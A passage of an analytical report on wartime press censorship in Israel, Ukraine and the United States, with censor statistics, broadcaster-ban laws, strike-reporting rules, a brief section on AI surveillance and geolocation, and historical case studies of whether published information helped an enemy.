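Politicians have tried to use the censor's office for their own purposes. Mandelblit said Netanyahu had pressed him to widen censorship even where there was no security reason for it. Three months after Kula took over, reports emerged that he had removed articles about one of Netanyahu's sons buying a home abroad, though the story became public anyway.

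### The yearly counts

Each year +972 and the Movement for Freedom of Information, an Israeli legal group, ask the censor for its totals. Freedom-of-information law does not bind the censor, so it chooses how much to disclose. The 2023 figures come from the article already named, and the 2024 figures come from +972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship*. The 2025 figures and the long-run averages come from Haggai Matar's June 2026 report, which circulates in French as Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour*.

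| Period | Items submitted | Banned | Partly cut | Share banned or cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 2011–2023 | just under 12,000 | about 320 | about 2,300 | about 22% |
| 2023 | 10,527 | 613 | 2,703 | 31% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38% |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 | 4,974 | 33% |

The 2023 row understates the war's effect on censorship, because Hamas attacked on 7 October and the first nine months of the year were comparatively quiet. The censor will not release monthly figures, which would separate the months before the attack from those after it. Before 2023, the worst year was 2014, when Israel fought an earlier war in Gaza and the censor banned 597 items and cut 3,122. At the low end, it banned 116 items and cut 1,403 in 2020, according to +972 Magazine.

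From 2024 to 2025, bans fell by more than half, while cuts fell by only a fifth. Both stayed at more than twice their long-run averages, although a ceasefire halted the Gaza war in October 2025.

The rise in interventions is only a partial measure of how much stricter the censor has become, because the total also depends on how much editors submit, and submissions in 2024 were four times those of 2022. If nervous editors submit everything, interventions can rise even if the censor's standards stay the same. The share of items banned or cut is a better guide, since a flood of harmless submissions should lower it, and that share rose. Either the censor became stricter or the news contained more real secrets. Oren Persico of The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media-criticism site, favours the second explanation, telling CJR that with more wars "there are just more things to censor". Nobody outside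 the unit can test this without the reasons for each decision, which the censor refuses to release.

Israel's military censor refuses to break its figures down by outlet or to say how often it forced removals after publication. For 2025 it added two categories without explaining either, listing one article as "delayed" and 92 as "returned without processing". It also reviews historical documents from the State Archives, which sent it 3,422 files in 2025, up from 2,436 documents the year before. The censor said it approved the vast majority unchanged, but it has never said how many of the rest had previously been open to the public.

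Editors do not submit everything they should to the censor. In 2023 it found 3,415 published items that they should have submitted but had not, roughly one for every three they did submit, and another 414 that broke its orders. The Seventh Eye made these figures public.

### Rules for a missile war

Early in the Gaza war, Israel's censor issued an order in English barring coverage of eight subjects, including weapons in use, leaks from the security cabinet and stories about hostages, The Intercept (2023) revealed. In the wars with Iran, a different concern was where missiles landed. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel gave police broad powers over reporting from impact sites, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israel uses Iran war to escalate assaults on press* (2025). Israel later admitted that more than 50 missiles had hit the country. The full extent of the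 damage might never be known, according to *Censorship limits reporting on missile damage* (2025), an AFP report in The Express Tribune.

On 5 March 2026, a week into the joint American and Israeli war with Iran, Kula told journalists to submit anything touching on the following subjects, including photographs and video:

- operational matters
- intelligence and defensive preparedness
- impact sites in Israel
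- the management of armaments, which covers stocks of munitions and interceptors, the readiness of aircraft and air defences, and the use of secret weapons
- weak points in attack and defence

Kula gave the aim as preventing "assistance to the enemy during wartime". Lieutenant Colonel Peter Lerner, a former army spokesman, was more specific and said that the rules stop Iran confirming whether it hit what it aimed at. Lax (2026), in *The Truth About Israel's Wartime Censorship*, makes the fullest public defence. Lax writes for HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias, and points out that foreign networks went on showing footage of strikes, that the ban was chiefly on live pictures and exact locations, and that Ukraine and the Gulf states have similar rules. (Evidence on whether such details actually help an enemy's gunners belongs to the study of incidents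 and is a separate matter from who imposes the rules.)

The security argument for censorship justifies hiding interceptor launch sites, but it is weaker for some of the decisions that foreign news managers in Israel described to Ziv in *How Israel is censoring damage reporting about the war on Iran*. The censor rejected long-exposure night photographs of interceptors that did not reveal where the launchers stood, and held back clips of a failed interception. In one case a missile hit its target and fragments struck a nearby educational facility, but reporters could mention only the facility. Such a report can be accurate in every sentence and still lead readers to believe that the missile missed its target. A senior manager at a foreign outlet told Ziv that official statements sometimes reported no damage where a target later turned out to have been hit, and that "our coverage of the war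 is not truthful".

Israel's army issued new censorship instructions to journalists in June 2026, when fighting with Iran flared up again. Gann (2026), in *Israels Armee verschickt neue Zensurvorgaben an Journalisten*, reported them from the copy that the government press office had sent to the German weekly *Die Zeit*. Media could write of "individual" missiles or "dozens" of them, but could not give exact numbers. Iran knows how many missiles it launched but may not know how many got through. An exact count of arrivals would help both Iran and Israelis judge how well its salvos survive the interceptors.

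On 5 March police in Haifa tried to disperse crews from CNN, Fox News, the BBC and other outlets. Two of the reporters told CPJ that officers had ordered them away although they were complying with the censor's guidelines. Itamar Ben-Gvir, the minister in charge of the police, promised "no concessions, no games". After the 2025 war, the government press office had said that press freedom was a fundamental right and that it treated Israeli and foreign journalists alike, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran strikes damage hard to assess under Israeli military censorship* (2025).

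### The foreign-broadcaster law

The censor deals with single items, so the government sought other powers to block whole channels. Communications Minister Shlomo Karhi took the Lebanese station Al Mayadeen off Israeli television in November 2023. In April 2024 parliament passed a temporary law against foreign broadcasters that harm state security, which was widely understood to target the Qatari network Al Jazeera first. The cabinet voted unanimously to shut the network down in Israel, and on 5 May officials raided the Jerusalem hotel room that served as its office.

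Ministers accused Al Jazeera of working with Hamas and inciting violence, an accusation the network called a dangerous lie. A month after the raid, Judge Shai Yaniv of the Tel Aviv District Court approved the 35-day closure when it had almost run out. Arab News reported that he relied on evidence he did not describe.

The 2024 broadcaster law depended on the state of emergency that the government declared after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Parliament ended that emergency on 1 December 2025. Israel has also been under a separate state of emergency continuously since 1948, because parliament keeps renewing it, and much ordinary legislation depends on it. The military censor's regulations depend on neither emergency.

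The broadcaster law should have ended with the wartime emergency. Later in December, however, parliament voted by 22 to 10, in a chamber of 120, to keep it until 31 December 2027 and to cut its link to any emergency, as The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities' power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security* reported. Karhi said that terrorist channels were out of bounds "in normal times as well as under a state of emergency". The law still has an end date, but the emergency that was the reason for making it temporary is no longer required.

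Under this version, the prime minister must first consult the security agencies and find that a channel threatens state security. One agency opinion supporting the finding is enough. With the approval of the cabinet or a ministerial committee, the communications minister can then stop the channel's broadcasts, close its offices, seize its equipment and block its website under a renewable 90-day order. The defence minister can be asked to block satellite reception, including in the West Bank.

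The earlier version of Israel's foreign media ban law required a court's approval and the new one does not, according to Arab News' *Israel extends foreign media ban law until end of 2027*. Judges still review the orders, however, and in October 2026 the district court approved the limits on Al Jazeera and Al Mayadeen for the thirteenth time (Persico, 2026, *המחוזי אישר בפעם ה-13 הגבלת שידורי אל-ג'זירה ואל-מיאדין*). The minister may now be able to act without a judge, with court review coming afterwards. The judge examined secret material that the government presented without the broadcasters in the room. He found in it a factual basis for real harm to state security, and therefore held that it did not matter that the war had stopped.

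Al Jazeera had already tried to appeal against rulings made in this way. Justice Kasher of the Supreme Court agreed in June that a legal fight should not be conducted "in the dark", but said that security left no choice. According to Persico (2026), in *העליון המליץ לאל-ג'זירה למשוך הערעור על הצווים נגדה*, he read the secret file himself, thought the lower court had been right and advised the network to withdraw. A judge therefore does check the government's evidence, but no one with a motive to find flaws in it does. One would expect thirteen approvals in a row whether the evidence was overwhelming or merely unopposed.

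In a separate challenge to the law itself, Al Jazeera and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel petitioned the High Court in July 2025, arguing that it violates freedom of expression and the public's right to information. According to Ben-Nun's *National security or freedom of speech?*, critics warned while the bill was before parliament that it could have a chilling effect on other outlets.

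In November 2023 Israel's parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to consume Hamas or Islamic State publications systematically and continuously in circumstances that suggest identification with either group. Unlike most censorship laws, which punish writers or publishers, this one punishes readers. It was due to expire in November 2025, and it is unclear whether it has been renewed.

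### Ukraine's widening rules on strike damage

Ukraine's early wartime restrictions were narrower and aimed to delay reporting. Order 73, which commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi issued soon after the 2022 invasion, kept the results of strikes secret only until an official announcement. Ministries later agreed with journalists on how long to wait before publishing, and the press largely tolerated both measures.

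The government also intervened in television news. On the first day of the invasion, the biggest broadcasting groups began to pool their news in one round-the-clock programme, the United News telethon, and a presidential decree made this policy in March 2022. The government wanted a unified message against Russian disinformation, and sharing airtime also kept the news on when missiles threatened any one studio. The telethon did not include three channels close to the opposition, and they lost their places on the digital broadcasting network in April 2022.

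Ukraine's telethon steered news coverage without banning any reporting, and viewers lost trust in it. Surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 69 per cent of Ukrainians trusted it in May 2022 and 36 per cent in February 2024. The public broadcaster withdrew its main channel in May 2024. Ukrainians could always turn to independent websites or the messaging app Telegram instead, which limited the harm and probably sped up the loss of trust.

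A 2023 Ukrainian decree called for measures to stop the spread of information that could reveal the location of critical infrastructure or sensitive technical details. On 28 November 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky went further with Decree 1151/2026, which orders the government to take urgent steps to stop the media covering the consequences of destruction at critical infrastructure, the time repairs will take, and the progress of protective structures at energy sites. The decree put into force a National Security and Defence Council decision of 23 October on protecting infrastructure in the coming heating season, according to 24 Kanal's *Зеленський доручив заборонити ЗМІ висвітлювати наслідки ударів по критичній інфраструктурі* (2026).

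Ukraine's official reason for the restrictions, unchanged since 2022, is that details of damage help Russia pick its next targets (Jyllands-Posten, *Zelenskyj vil begrænse mediers dækning af angreb på infrastruktur*, 2026). The timing supports this, since Russia was stepping up its bombardment ahead of winter (The Straits Times, *Ukraine restricts reporting on impact of Russian strikes*, 2026). An attacker who knows a repair date can time the next salvo for the week the engineers finish. Knowing which transformers do not yet have concrete shelters also helps an attacker.

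Critics mostly object to the decree's breadth. The Institute of Mass Information observed that "consequences of destruction", taken literally, would cover any report that half a city has no heating or that energy workers have died in an attack. Residents already know when they have no heating, and Russia very likely knows too. The decree also sets no point after which reporting becomes lawful again, unlike the agreed waiting times.

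The reporting ban's legal force is also doubtful. *Is Ukraine's new reporting ban a security measure* (Sukhov 2026) reports the institute's analysis that a council decision enacted by the president binds ministries, not newspapers, and that the decree creates neither an offence nor a penalty. Ukraine's constitution forbids censorship, and the institute reads martial law as allowing the state to regulate how certain kinds of media operate but not to ban coverage of a whole topic. The government would therefore have to take further steps, which the institute says might include closing official sources, keeping reporters away from particular sites, issuing guidelines, or proposing a law with administrative or criminal liability. Guidelines would add little to the present rules, while a criminal offence would be the strictest restriction on Ukraine's domestic press in this war.

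Dmytro Lytvyn, the president's spokesman, said the cabinet, the Security Service and other agencies would work out the restrictions. They had published no rules by 3 December, and the decree itself did not directly forbid editors from doing anything.

Critics also suspect that officials wanted to hide theft. The decree came amid reported investigations into the alleged embezzlement of money meant for protecting energy sites. A year earlier, Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau had accused a group of insiders of taking kickbacks of 10 to 15 per cent from contractors of Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. Reporters cannot easily investigate whether a contractor built the shelters it was paid for if they are forbidden to report on the shelters' progress. The timing does not prove that the critics are right, and information about unfinished shelters would be as useful to Russian planners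 as to auditors. But the decree does not separate security details from spending, and a rule that withheld locations and current status while allowing reporting on contracts and prices would serve the security aim without blocking coverage of corruption.

Relations between the press and the government were already bad. Shortly before the decree, the leading news site *Ukrainska Pravda* reported pressure from a close ally of Zelensky and from the Security Service. Days after it, that site and a sister outlet, New Voice, lost the critical infrastructure status that had let them keep some of their staff out of the army. Control over this status gives the government leverage over newsrooms that an ordinary censor lacks. The government was tightening the criteria across many industries at the time, though the two outlets were among the first affected.

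Ukrainian editors have resisted censorship. In July 2026 a court banned a report about the brother of a top official, but 27 outlets published it anyway. Such a ban works against individual newsrooms but fails when enough of them defy it together.

### The United States: pressure without a censorship law

No US official has the powers that Byron Price held over cables and mail in 1942, or that Kula holds over news copy. The First Amendment makes prior restraint of the press almost impossible. Some American coverage of the Iran war still passed through a censor because it came from Israel. On 3 March, the CNN anchor Erin Burnett told viewers from Tel Aviv that interceptors were going up and that the network would not show them live. CNN told the Columbia Journalism Review that it followed local law on launch sites and live interceptions, reported every Iranian strike and kept full editorial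 control.

Within the United States, the pressure came through the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the local stations that carry the big networks. On 14 March 2026, after President Trump complained about coverage of the war, the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, warned broadcasters on social media to correct what he called hoaxes and news distortions before their licences came up for renewal. He argued that stations use public airwaves and must by law serve the public interest in return.

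The threat was legally weak. The commission's founding statute forbids it to censor, revoking a licence requires a long proceeding that the station can fight in court, and the next round of television renewals does not begin until 2028. No station lost its licence over war coverage that spring. The threat matters because station owners need the commission's goodwill for other things, such as mergers. In September 2025 Carr criticised a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and within hours two large station groups, one of which needed the commission's approval for a takeover, said they would drop his show. ABC suspended it for almost a week. The episode had nothing to do with war, but it is the clearest recent example of a regulator influencing a broadcaster without issuing an order.

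In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon made reporters' access to its building conditional on signing new rules. The rules required official approval for the release of even unclassified information, and allowed the department to label journalists security risks and revoke their passes for soliciting unauthorised disclosures from its staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called access a privilege, and the department described the rules as common-sense protection for secrets and for people in the building. News organisations replied that defence reporting consists mostly of asking officials for information they have not announced.

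Almost all the major news outlets refused to sign the Defense Department's press policy, including Fox News, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's former employer. In mid-October 2025 dozens of reporters handed in their passes and walked out, and the department replaced them with a press corps drawn largely from conservative outlets. *The New York Times* sued in December. On 20 March 2026, three weeks into the Iran war, Judge Paul Friedman ruled that central parts of the policy were unconstitutional. The department said it would appeal, closed the area of the building where reporters had worked and announced that journalists would need an escort inside.

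A reporter without a pass can still call sources and publish what they say, so losing a pass is far less restrictive than what an Israeli editor faces. But the courts have been slow, as they were in 1919. The judge ruled five months after the walkout, and the department responded with a new restriction within days.

### What the counts leave out

Israel's censor is unusual in releasing figures, though it does so reluctantly. Ukraine and the United States have no equivalent figures, because nobody counts the stories that Ukrainian editors hold for 12 hours or American station managers quietly drop. Even the Israeli figures cover only disputes over copy that journalists had already written.

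The largest omission from Israeli news in these years is the suffering of civilians in Gaza, which the censor does not stop the media from describing. +972 has said so repeatedly while attacking the censor for other things. Matar reported in 2026 that the leading investigative programmes on commercial television had not dealt with military policy in Gaza or the West Bank once in two and a half years, and called this a deliberate choice. Gideon Levy, a *Haaretz* columnist, told CJR that self-censorship had always done more for the government's line than military censorship, and that reporters now display the censor's approval "as if it's a source of pride". Both men are on the left of Israeli journalism and have a low opinion of their colleagues. Still, they oppose the censor, and their claim is more credible because it weakens their own case against it.

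Fear of the state is only one cause of self-censorship in the Israeli press. Persico argues that the Israeli public is so sensitive to news that might help the enemy that it would prefer harsher censorship. A commercial channel that could lose viewers over such news therefore has reason to omit it without being told to. Habit is another cause. Sima Vaknin-Gil, who retired in 2015 after ten years as chief censor, described journalists' "Pavlovian" conditioning in an interview with Baz (2015), *לצנזור יש כוח מטורף ביד. מה יקרה אם מחר אחליט להתפרע?*. If she was right, a low number of interventions by the censor in a quiet year may reflect journalists' self-censorship rather than the censor's tolerance.

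Foreign correspondents face pressure that the censor's figures don't measure. Israel has kept them from entering Gaza independently, citing their safety and the risk of disrupting operations, and some have had trouble entering Israel itself. Zman Yisrael's *כדי לעבוד בישראל צריך לצנזר את עצמך* (2026) describes a British reporter whom airport officials questioned about his views on Israel and Hamas and at first turned away. It also describes a German reporter who failed to get a work visa after the Diaspora Ministry objected to calls for sanctions on Israel. The German reporter concluded that working there as a journalist required self-censorship. Two cases do not show how many of her colleagues agree, and those who do have little reason to say so publicly.

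### Is anyone using AI for this?

No published evidence shows the Israeli censor, the Ukrainian authorities or the American agencies using AI to decide what the press may publish. The Israeli censor monitors the media and social networks for violations, and finding 3,415 unsubmitted items in a year suggests either many readers or some software, but it has not said how it does this. The only tool it is known to have announced is of the oldest kind, a system that searched the web for keywords chosen in advance. Vaknin-Gil unveiled it during her term, according to IPV Security, an Israeli company's security-news site. She said that a censor who tried to catch everything would lose both relevance and moral standing, and that her staff did not monitor private citizens' Facebook pages.

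The Israeli army uses an AI system called Morpheus to scan the public social media accounts of about 170,000 active-duty soldiers. It checks text, images and video for possible security leaks, such as a clip filmed inside a base or a glimpse of a sensitive weapon. Morpheus alerts information-security officers, who review each case and may tell the soldier to delete the post, according to Ynet's *IDF deploys new AI system to track soldiers' social media leaks*. The army plans to add automatic warnings to soldiers' phones. Morpheus does not read private accounts and, for legal reasons, excludes reservists, according to Israel National News.

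Much of what Morpheus looks for is also on the censor's list. Using a similar program to scan news sites would be a small technical step. The legal barrier is also lower than it looks, because the censor already has authority over published material and the scanning would not involve reservists' privacy. This is a projection, and no report says the army plans to do it.

Israel's military censor is part of military intelligence, which also includes Unit 8200, an interception unit. The unit has been building a large language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations among Palestinians in the occupied territories, according to Abraham (2025), in *كيف تحول "إسرائيل" الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى أداة قمع واضطهاد؟*, a translation of a joint investigation by +972, its Hebrew partner Local Call and *The Guardian*. Nothing connects the model to press censorship. In Ukraine, the published accounts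 of the November decree mention no software. In the United States, the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic concerned surveillance of Americans, among other uses of its models, but not the vetting of news.

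## Incident reports: does published information help an enemy?

Officials in Israel, Ukraine and the United States have all defended wartime secrecy on the ground that published details help the enemy. For that to be true of a particular story or post, four conditions must hold:

- The enemy does not already know the information.
- It learns the information from the publication, in time to use it.
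- It can act on the information, for instance because it has a missile in range.
- It would not have got the same information another way in time.

A video that reveals an air-defence battery's position may help an enemy find it only a few hours sooner. If someone posts the video on Monday night, for example, an enemy drone might have photographed the battery on Tuesday anyway.

All four conditions must hold for published information to cause harm, so harm is less likely than any one of them. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance of harm is one in sixteen. That may still justify censorship when the possible loss is large enough, because a small chance of losing a whole codebreaking operation can matter more than the certain loss of a truck.

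### The Midway story

On 7 June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known in advance of Japan's plan to attack Midway, and it listed Japanese warships by name. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had picked up the list on a navy transport carrying survivors of a sunken aircraft carrier. The list closely matched a secret navy message of 31 May, even repeating its mistakes. The navy had compiled that message by reading Japan's coded radio traffic. The *Tribune* did not mention codes, but a Japanese officer who saw the story might have guessed that the navy could read Japan's coded messages.

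The voluntary press code forbade naming American and Allied ships but not enemy ones. The government convened a grand jury anyway. The jurors refused to indict because Admiral Ernest King would not let his codebreakers testify and they never learned what the secret was. King feared that a trial would keep the story in the news, according to Prados (2017), who edited the unsealed records for the National Security Archive.

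Most of the conditions held. Japan did not know that the Americans were reading its messages, it could have replaced the code, and it had no other obvious way of finding out. It is still unclear whether the story ever reached Tokyo. The FBI checked which newspapers could have been seen by Japanese diplomats and businessmen detained in the United States before they sailed home on 18 June, and found that they had very limited access.

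American codebreakers at Pearl Harbor believed the Tribune story had alerted Japan. Japan changed a key naval code on 15 August, only two months after the previous change, and the codebreakers needed nearly four months to break the new version, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2007). The historian Elliot Carlson, who sued to open the grand jury records, disagrees. He told Rosenberg-Douglas (2017), in *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code*, that Japan altered parts of the code every few months throughout the war but kept the same basic system. A navy that knew the enemy was reading its messages would have replaced the system.

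Carlson's argument is stronger, though it does not rule out that a vaguer suspicion led Japan to bring a routine change forward. Even then, the *Tribune* would not be the only possible source of that suspicion. On 5 July the radio star Walter Winchell told his listeners that intercepted messages had twice changed the fate of the civilised world. On 7 August the attorney general held a press conference to announce the grand jury, but the codebooks changed only eight days later, which is very little time to reissue them to a fleet spread across the Pacific.

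### Congressman May and the depth charges

Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, received secret briefings while touring Pacific bases in 1943. In June he told a press conference that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges too shallow. News agencies carried the remark the same day and a Honolulu paper printed it. Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific submarines, said after the war that the remark had "cost us ten submarines and 800 officers and men". No document connects it to any loss, according to *The Congressman Who Accidentally Told Japan How to Sink American Submarines* (2026).

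Japan already had a depth charge with deeper settings when May spoke in 1943. Early in the war, its standard model could explode only at 98 or 197 feet, with a 292-foot setting added later, according to the U.S. Navy's *Submarine Report* (1949). In 1942, Japan adopted a new model with settings down to 480 feet, and crews probably used both during 1943 until the old stock ran out. Escort crews could still have ignored the deeper settings until May revealed that they were setting their charges too shallow. But American submarine crews kept reporting charges that exploded harmlessly overhead, especially in the first two years of the war, a period that ended about six months after the press conference, according to the same report's section on *Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons*.

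Lockwood's figure of ten also looks high against the total. The United States lost 52 submarines in the war, and in 1949 the navy still did not know for certain what had happened to 36 of them. The navy's engineers attributed about 25 losses to depth charges or aerial bombs, mostly as "probably or possibly". Ten would be 40 percent of those 25, some of which, such as the *Perch* in March 1942, were lost before May spoke.

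The *Wahoo*, lost in October 1943, is a poor example of a submarine lost because of May's disclosure, though it is often cited as one. A Japanese aircraft caught it on the surface and attacked as it dived, and ships then followed its trail of leaking oil. The wreck lies at 213 feet, so the old 197-foot depth-charge setting nearly reached the sea bed.

A censor would still have been right to stop May's remark, because in June 1943 the censor would not have known that Japan was already producing the deeper charge. The US Navy learned much of what it knew about Japanese anti-submarine weapons only after the war, when its investigators reached Japan.

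### Strikes in Ukraine

In three Ukrainian cases from 2022 a strike followed a publication and someone publicly connected the two.

| Site | What appeared first | Time until the strike | Who made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroville shopping centre, Kyiv | A resident's TikTok video of Ukrainian forces | About 25 days | Ukraine's Security Service |
| Kyiv Armoured Plant | A television report, then coordinates on the pro-Russian Telegram channel Rybar | Nine days from the broadcast, two from the coordinates | Rybar |
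| Wagner mercenaries' base, Popasna | A Russian reporter's photograph with a street sign in it | About a week | Ukraine's governor of Luhansk |

The Retroville strike killed at least eight people. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Cracks Down on Suspected Russian Collaborators* reports that the Security Service detained the man who had posted the video on the first day of the invasion, published his apology and said that he had been a spotter for the enemy "consciously or unconsciously". Romanenko (2022), *Ukrainian security forces apprehend tik-toker who posted photos of Ukrainian Armed Forces*, reports that Ukrainian troops had been stationed next to the centre. But the strike came 25 days after the video was posted. If the troops had left by then, the video was out of date, and if they had stayed, Russian drones, satellites and agents had had more than three weeks to find them. The only evidence that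 the video led to the strike is the statement of the service that arrested the man and what he said in its custody.

The Kyiv Armoured Plant case is much better documented. On 7 April 2022 the Ukrainian channel 1+1 showed mechanics converting captured Russian vehicles, in a report filmed entirely indoors. *Killer Coordinates* (Dorjbayar, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) retraces how Rybar could have found the building. The reporter had mentioned factories that repair T-72 tanks, and Ukraine has only a handful of such factories. Wall colours, window sizes and ceiling height would have narrowed the choice to one plant, and Google Earth images would have narrowed it to one workshop. Rybar published the coordinates on 14 April and commented that the place was worth several missiles. Russia hit the workshop on the night of 15 April and killed at least three people.

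Russia certainly got the information in time and could act on it. The plant was no secret, but the broadcast may have revealed the workshop and what was in it. The building could hold only about ten vehicles, and Mart de Kruif, a retired Dutch general, told the investigators that it was a low-value target and that the strike was largely propaganda. That makes a link between the broadcast and the strike more plausible, since an army might well choose a poor target because television had just made it famous. 1+1 broadcast the report even though Order 73 was already in force.

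Ukraine, which fired the missiles at Popasna, said it had used the photograph. An attacker knows best how it found a target, but if the real source was an agent, it has reason to credit a careless journalist instead. The BBC's *Ukraine hits Russian Wagner mercenary HQ in east* noted that the broadcaster could not confirm the connection. Armies also blame carelessness on their own side. According to PBS, after a Ukrainian strike killed dozens of Russian soldiers in a school building at Makiivka, a Russian general said their phone signals had given them away, but the commanders who had put hundreds of men in one building had reason to prefer that explanation.

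The official evidence is thinner for footage of damage than for footage of troops. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU identifies bloggers who published video of sites hit by enemy missiles* concerns four Kyiv residents who filmed a missile attack on 2 January. The service said that Russia "could" use their videos to adjust later strikes. The service's *SSU calls not to take photo or video of enemy strikes* presents a man whose film of a damaged critical infrastructure facility had spread online. He admitted that Russia might have used it to improve its aim, but the only use he described was in propaganda.

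### Why such reports seldom settle the matter

Incident reports start from a strike and look back for a publication, so they miss publications that no strike followed. By June 2022 Rybar had posted more than 150 sets of coordinates, including those of bridges and railway stations. To estimate how much the posts helped Russia, a researcher would need to know how many of those places Russia hit and how many similar places it hit that Rybar had not posted, and one well-documented strike is not enough to determine either number.

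The witnesses also have reasons to be biased. Rybar raises donations on its reputation, the Security Service wants people to stop filming, and Lockwood was mourning his crews. The attacker's targeting files could settle the question, but they rarely come out during a war. They do not always settle it afterwards either. American investigators searched Japan in 1945, but people still argue about whether Andrew May's disclosure helped the Japanese.

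### Impact sites that satellites can see

The last condition is especially hard to meet when censors hide missile impacts, because satellites can observe the same sites. Israeli media could not report direct hits on military bases during the war of June 2025. Iran International's *Iran hit five Israeli military bases in 12-day war* (2025) reports that *The Telegraph* published satellite radar data on the strikes eleven days after the ceasefire. The data, from academics at Oregon State University, suggested that six Iranian missiles had hit five bases, including an air base and an intelligence centre. The Israeli army would not discuss damage to its bases, The Express Tribune (2025) reported.

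A phone video can be online within a minute of an impact. Even Planet Labs, which has more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land only once a day. A ban on live footage can therefore deny an enemy its quickest way of checking its aim. Satellites also show damage to a roof better than damage inside the building, so bans on filming inside stay useful for longer. A ban on reporting that the building was hit loses most of its military value after about a day, at least against an enemy with good satellite images.

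During the 2026 war with Iran, the United States also tried to stop information from getting out through satellite images. On 6 March, Planet Labs began delaying its images of the region by four days, and it soon extended the delay to two weeks, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* (Ynet, 2026) reported that in April, at the US government's request, the company indefinitely withheld images taken since 9 March. American law has let the government order such blackouts since 1992, under a power called shutter control, but the government has never formally used it. A request to a company is also much harder to challenge under the First Amendment than an order to a newspaper.

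Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute told Hvylya that commercial images were now good enough to help with targeting and damage assessment, and that the usual delays of a day or two were never meant for a war lasting months. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, accepted the case for a delay but not for an indefinite blackout. He told the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) that two weeks "solves the targeting problem" and guessed that embarrassment explained the rest of the blackout.

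The strongest evidence against the blackout is that Iran had other sources of satellite pictures. The same article reported no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's pictures. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had bought a Chinese-built satellite in late 2024 and used it to guide strikes on American bases, according to leaked Iranian military documents described in The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). China dismissed the report as untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports* (2026). Iran also published its own satellite pictures of more than a hundred strikes. *The Washington Post* checked them against older Planet Labs images, and they appeared genuine. American pictures could still help Iran track moving targets, because more sources mean more frequent pictures.

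### What AI adds to the censor's case

AI makes it easier for an enemy to learn something from published footage in time to act on it. Rybar, which claimed to have more than 150 volunteers, needed a week to locate the 1+1 footage. An AI model that can recognise buildings, signs and vegetation could attempt the same work on every video posted in a city each day. In June 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat asked 20 models to locate 25 of its own travel photographs. Only three, all from OpenAI, did better than Google Lens, an image-search tool. Models have improved a great deal since, and travel photographs are an imperfect guide to how well a model would locate footage of a burning warehouse. Protection can be as simple as blurring the background, as a Ukrainian video blogger did when showing one of the captured vehicles after the Kyiv strike.

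An adversary's automated reading of open sources is already documented for satellite pictures, but not for residents' posts. MizarVision, a Chinese company, used AI to identify American fighter jets, fuel depots and radars across the Middle East and published the results, according to International Business Times UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. The United States sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies on 8 May 2026. Army Recognition, a defence trade publication, repeated an ABC report that American intelligence believed Iran was using the pictures to aim missiles and drones. Neither account identifies a strike that depended on the pictures.

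Software of this kind can combine details that are harmless on their own, such as a street sign in one clip and a row of parked lorries in another, which gives censors reason to hide more. But an enemy whose software already finds aircraft and radars in satellite images needs a resident's video less, which weakens the case for punishing the resident for posting it.

AI also lets people fabricate footage. During the June 2025 war, BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that the three most-viewed fake videos together had more than 100 million views. Many of the fakes exaggerated Iran's military power or showed invented damage in Israel. View counts are weak evidence of how many people believed the videos or acted on them. Fakes can make open sources less useful to an attacker, who must work out which impacts are real. But they also create a problem for censors, because the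 quickest way to disprove a fake picture of a burning air base is to publish a real picture of the base.

### What silence costs

Publishing information helps the public under much the same conditions as it helps an enemy. People must not already know it, must hear it in time, must be able to act on it and must have no other source for it. The six people killed by a balloon bomb in Oregon in 1945 had received no warning from the press. No one can prove that a newspaper article would have kept them away from the bomb, and what would have happened is as hard to settle here as it is for the *Wahoo*. A comparison should therefore allow the same uncertainty about the benefits of publication as about its harms.

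Failures are easier to document than missed warnings. An Iranian drone killed six American service members at an operations centre in Kuwait, and on 2 March 2026 CNN published satellite pictures of the wrecked centre before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. *The Washington Post* later counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Iran had already published pictures of most of them, so by then secrecy was mainly hiding the damage from Americans.

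On 28 February a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed that the United States was responsible. Reporters used satellite images to show that it probably was, and an American military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). In May Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still telling Congress that the strike was under investigation. The reporters could get the images because Planet Labs did not begin delaying their release until 6 March. If a two-week delay had already been in force, the images would have come out in mid-March. Under the April policy, the company would have decided whether to release them at all.

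## Automated surveillance begun in an emergency: the United States and France

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 in the United States and January 2015 in France, both countries gave software much of the work of gathering information about the public. These programmes were not censorship, because they blocked no articles and banned no broadcasts. But they have long records that outside bodies have inspected, and those records show what happened to automated monitoring after the initial alarm had passed. The programmes may also have affected speech. Researchers have studied how people changed what they read and searched for after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, disclosed the American programmes in 2013.

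### The programme of October 2001

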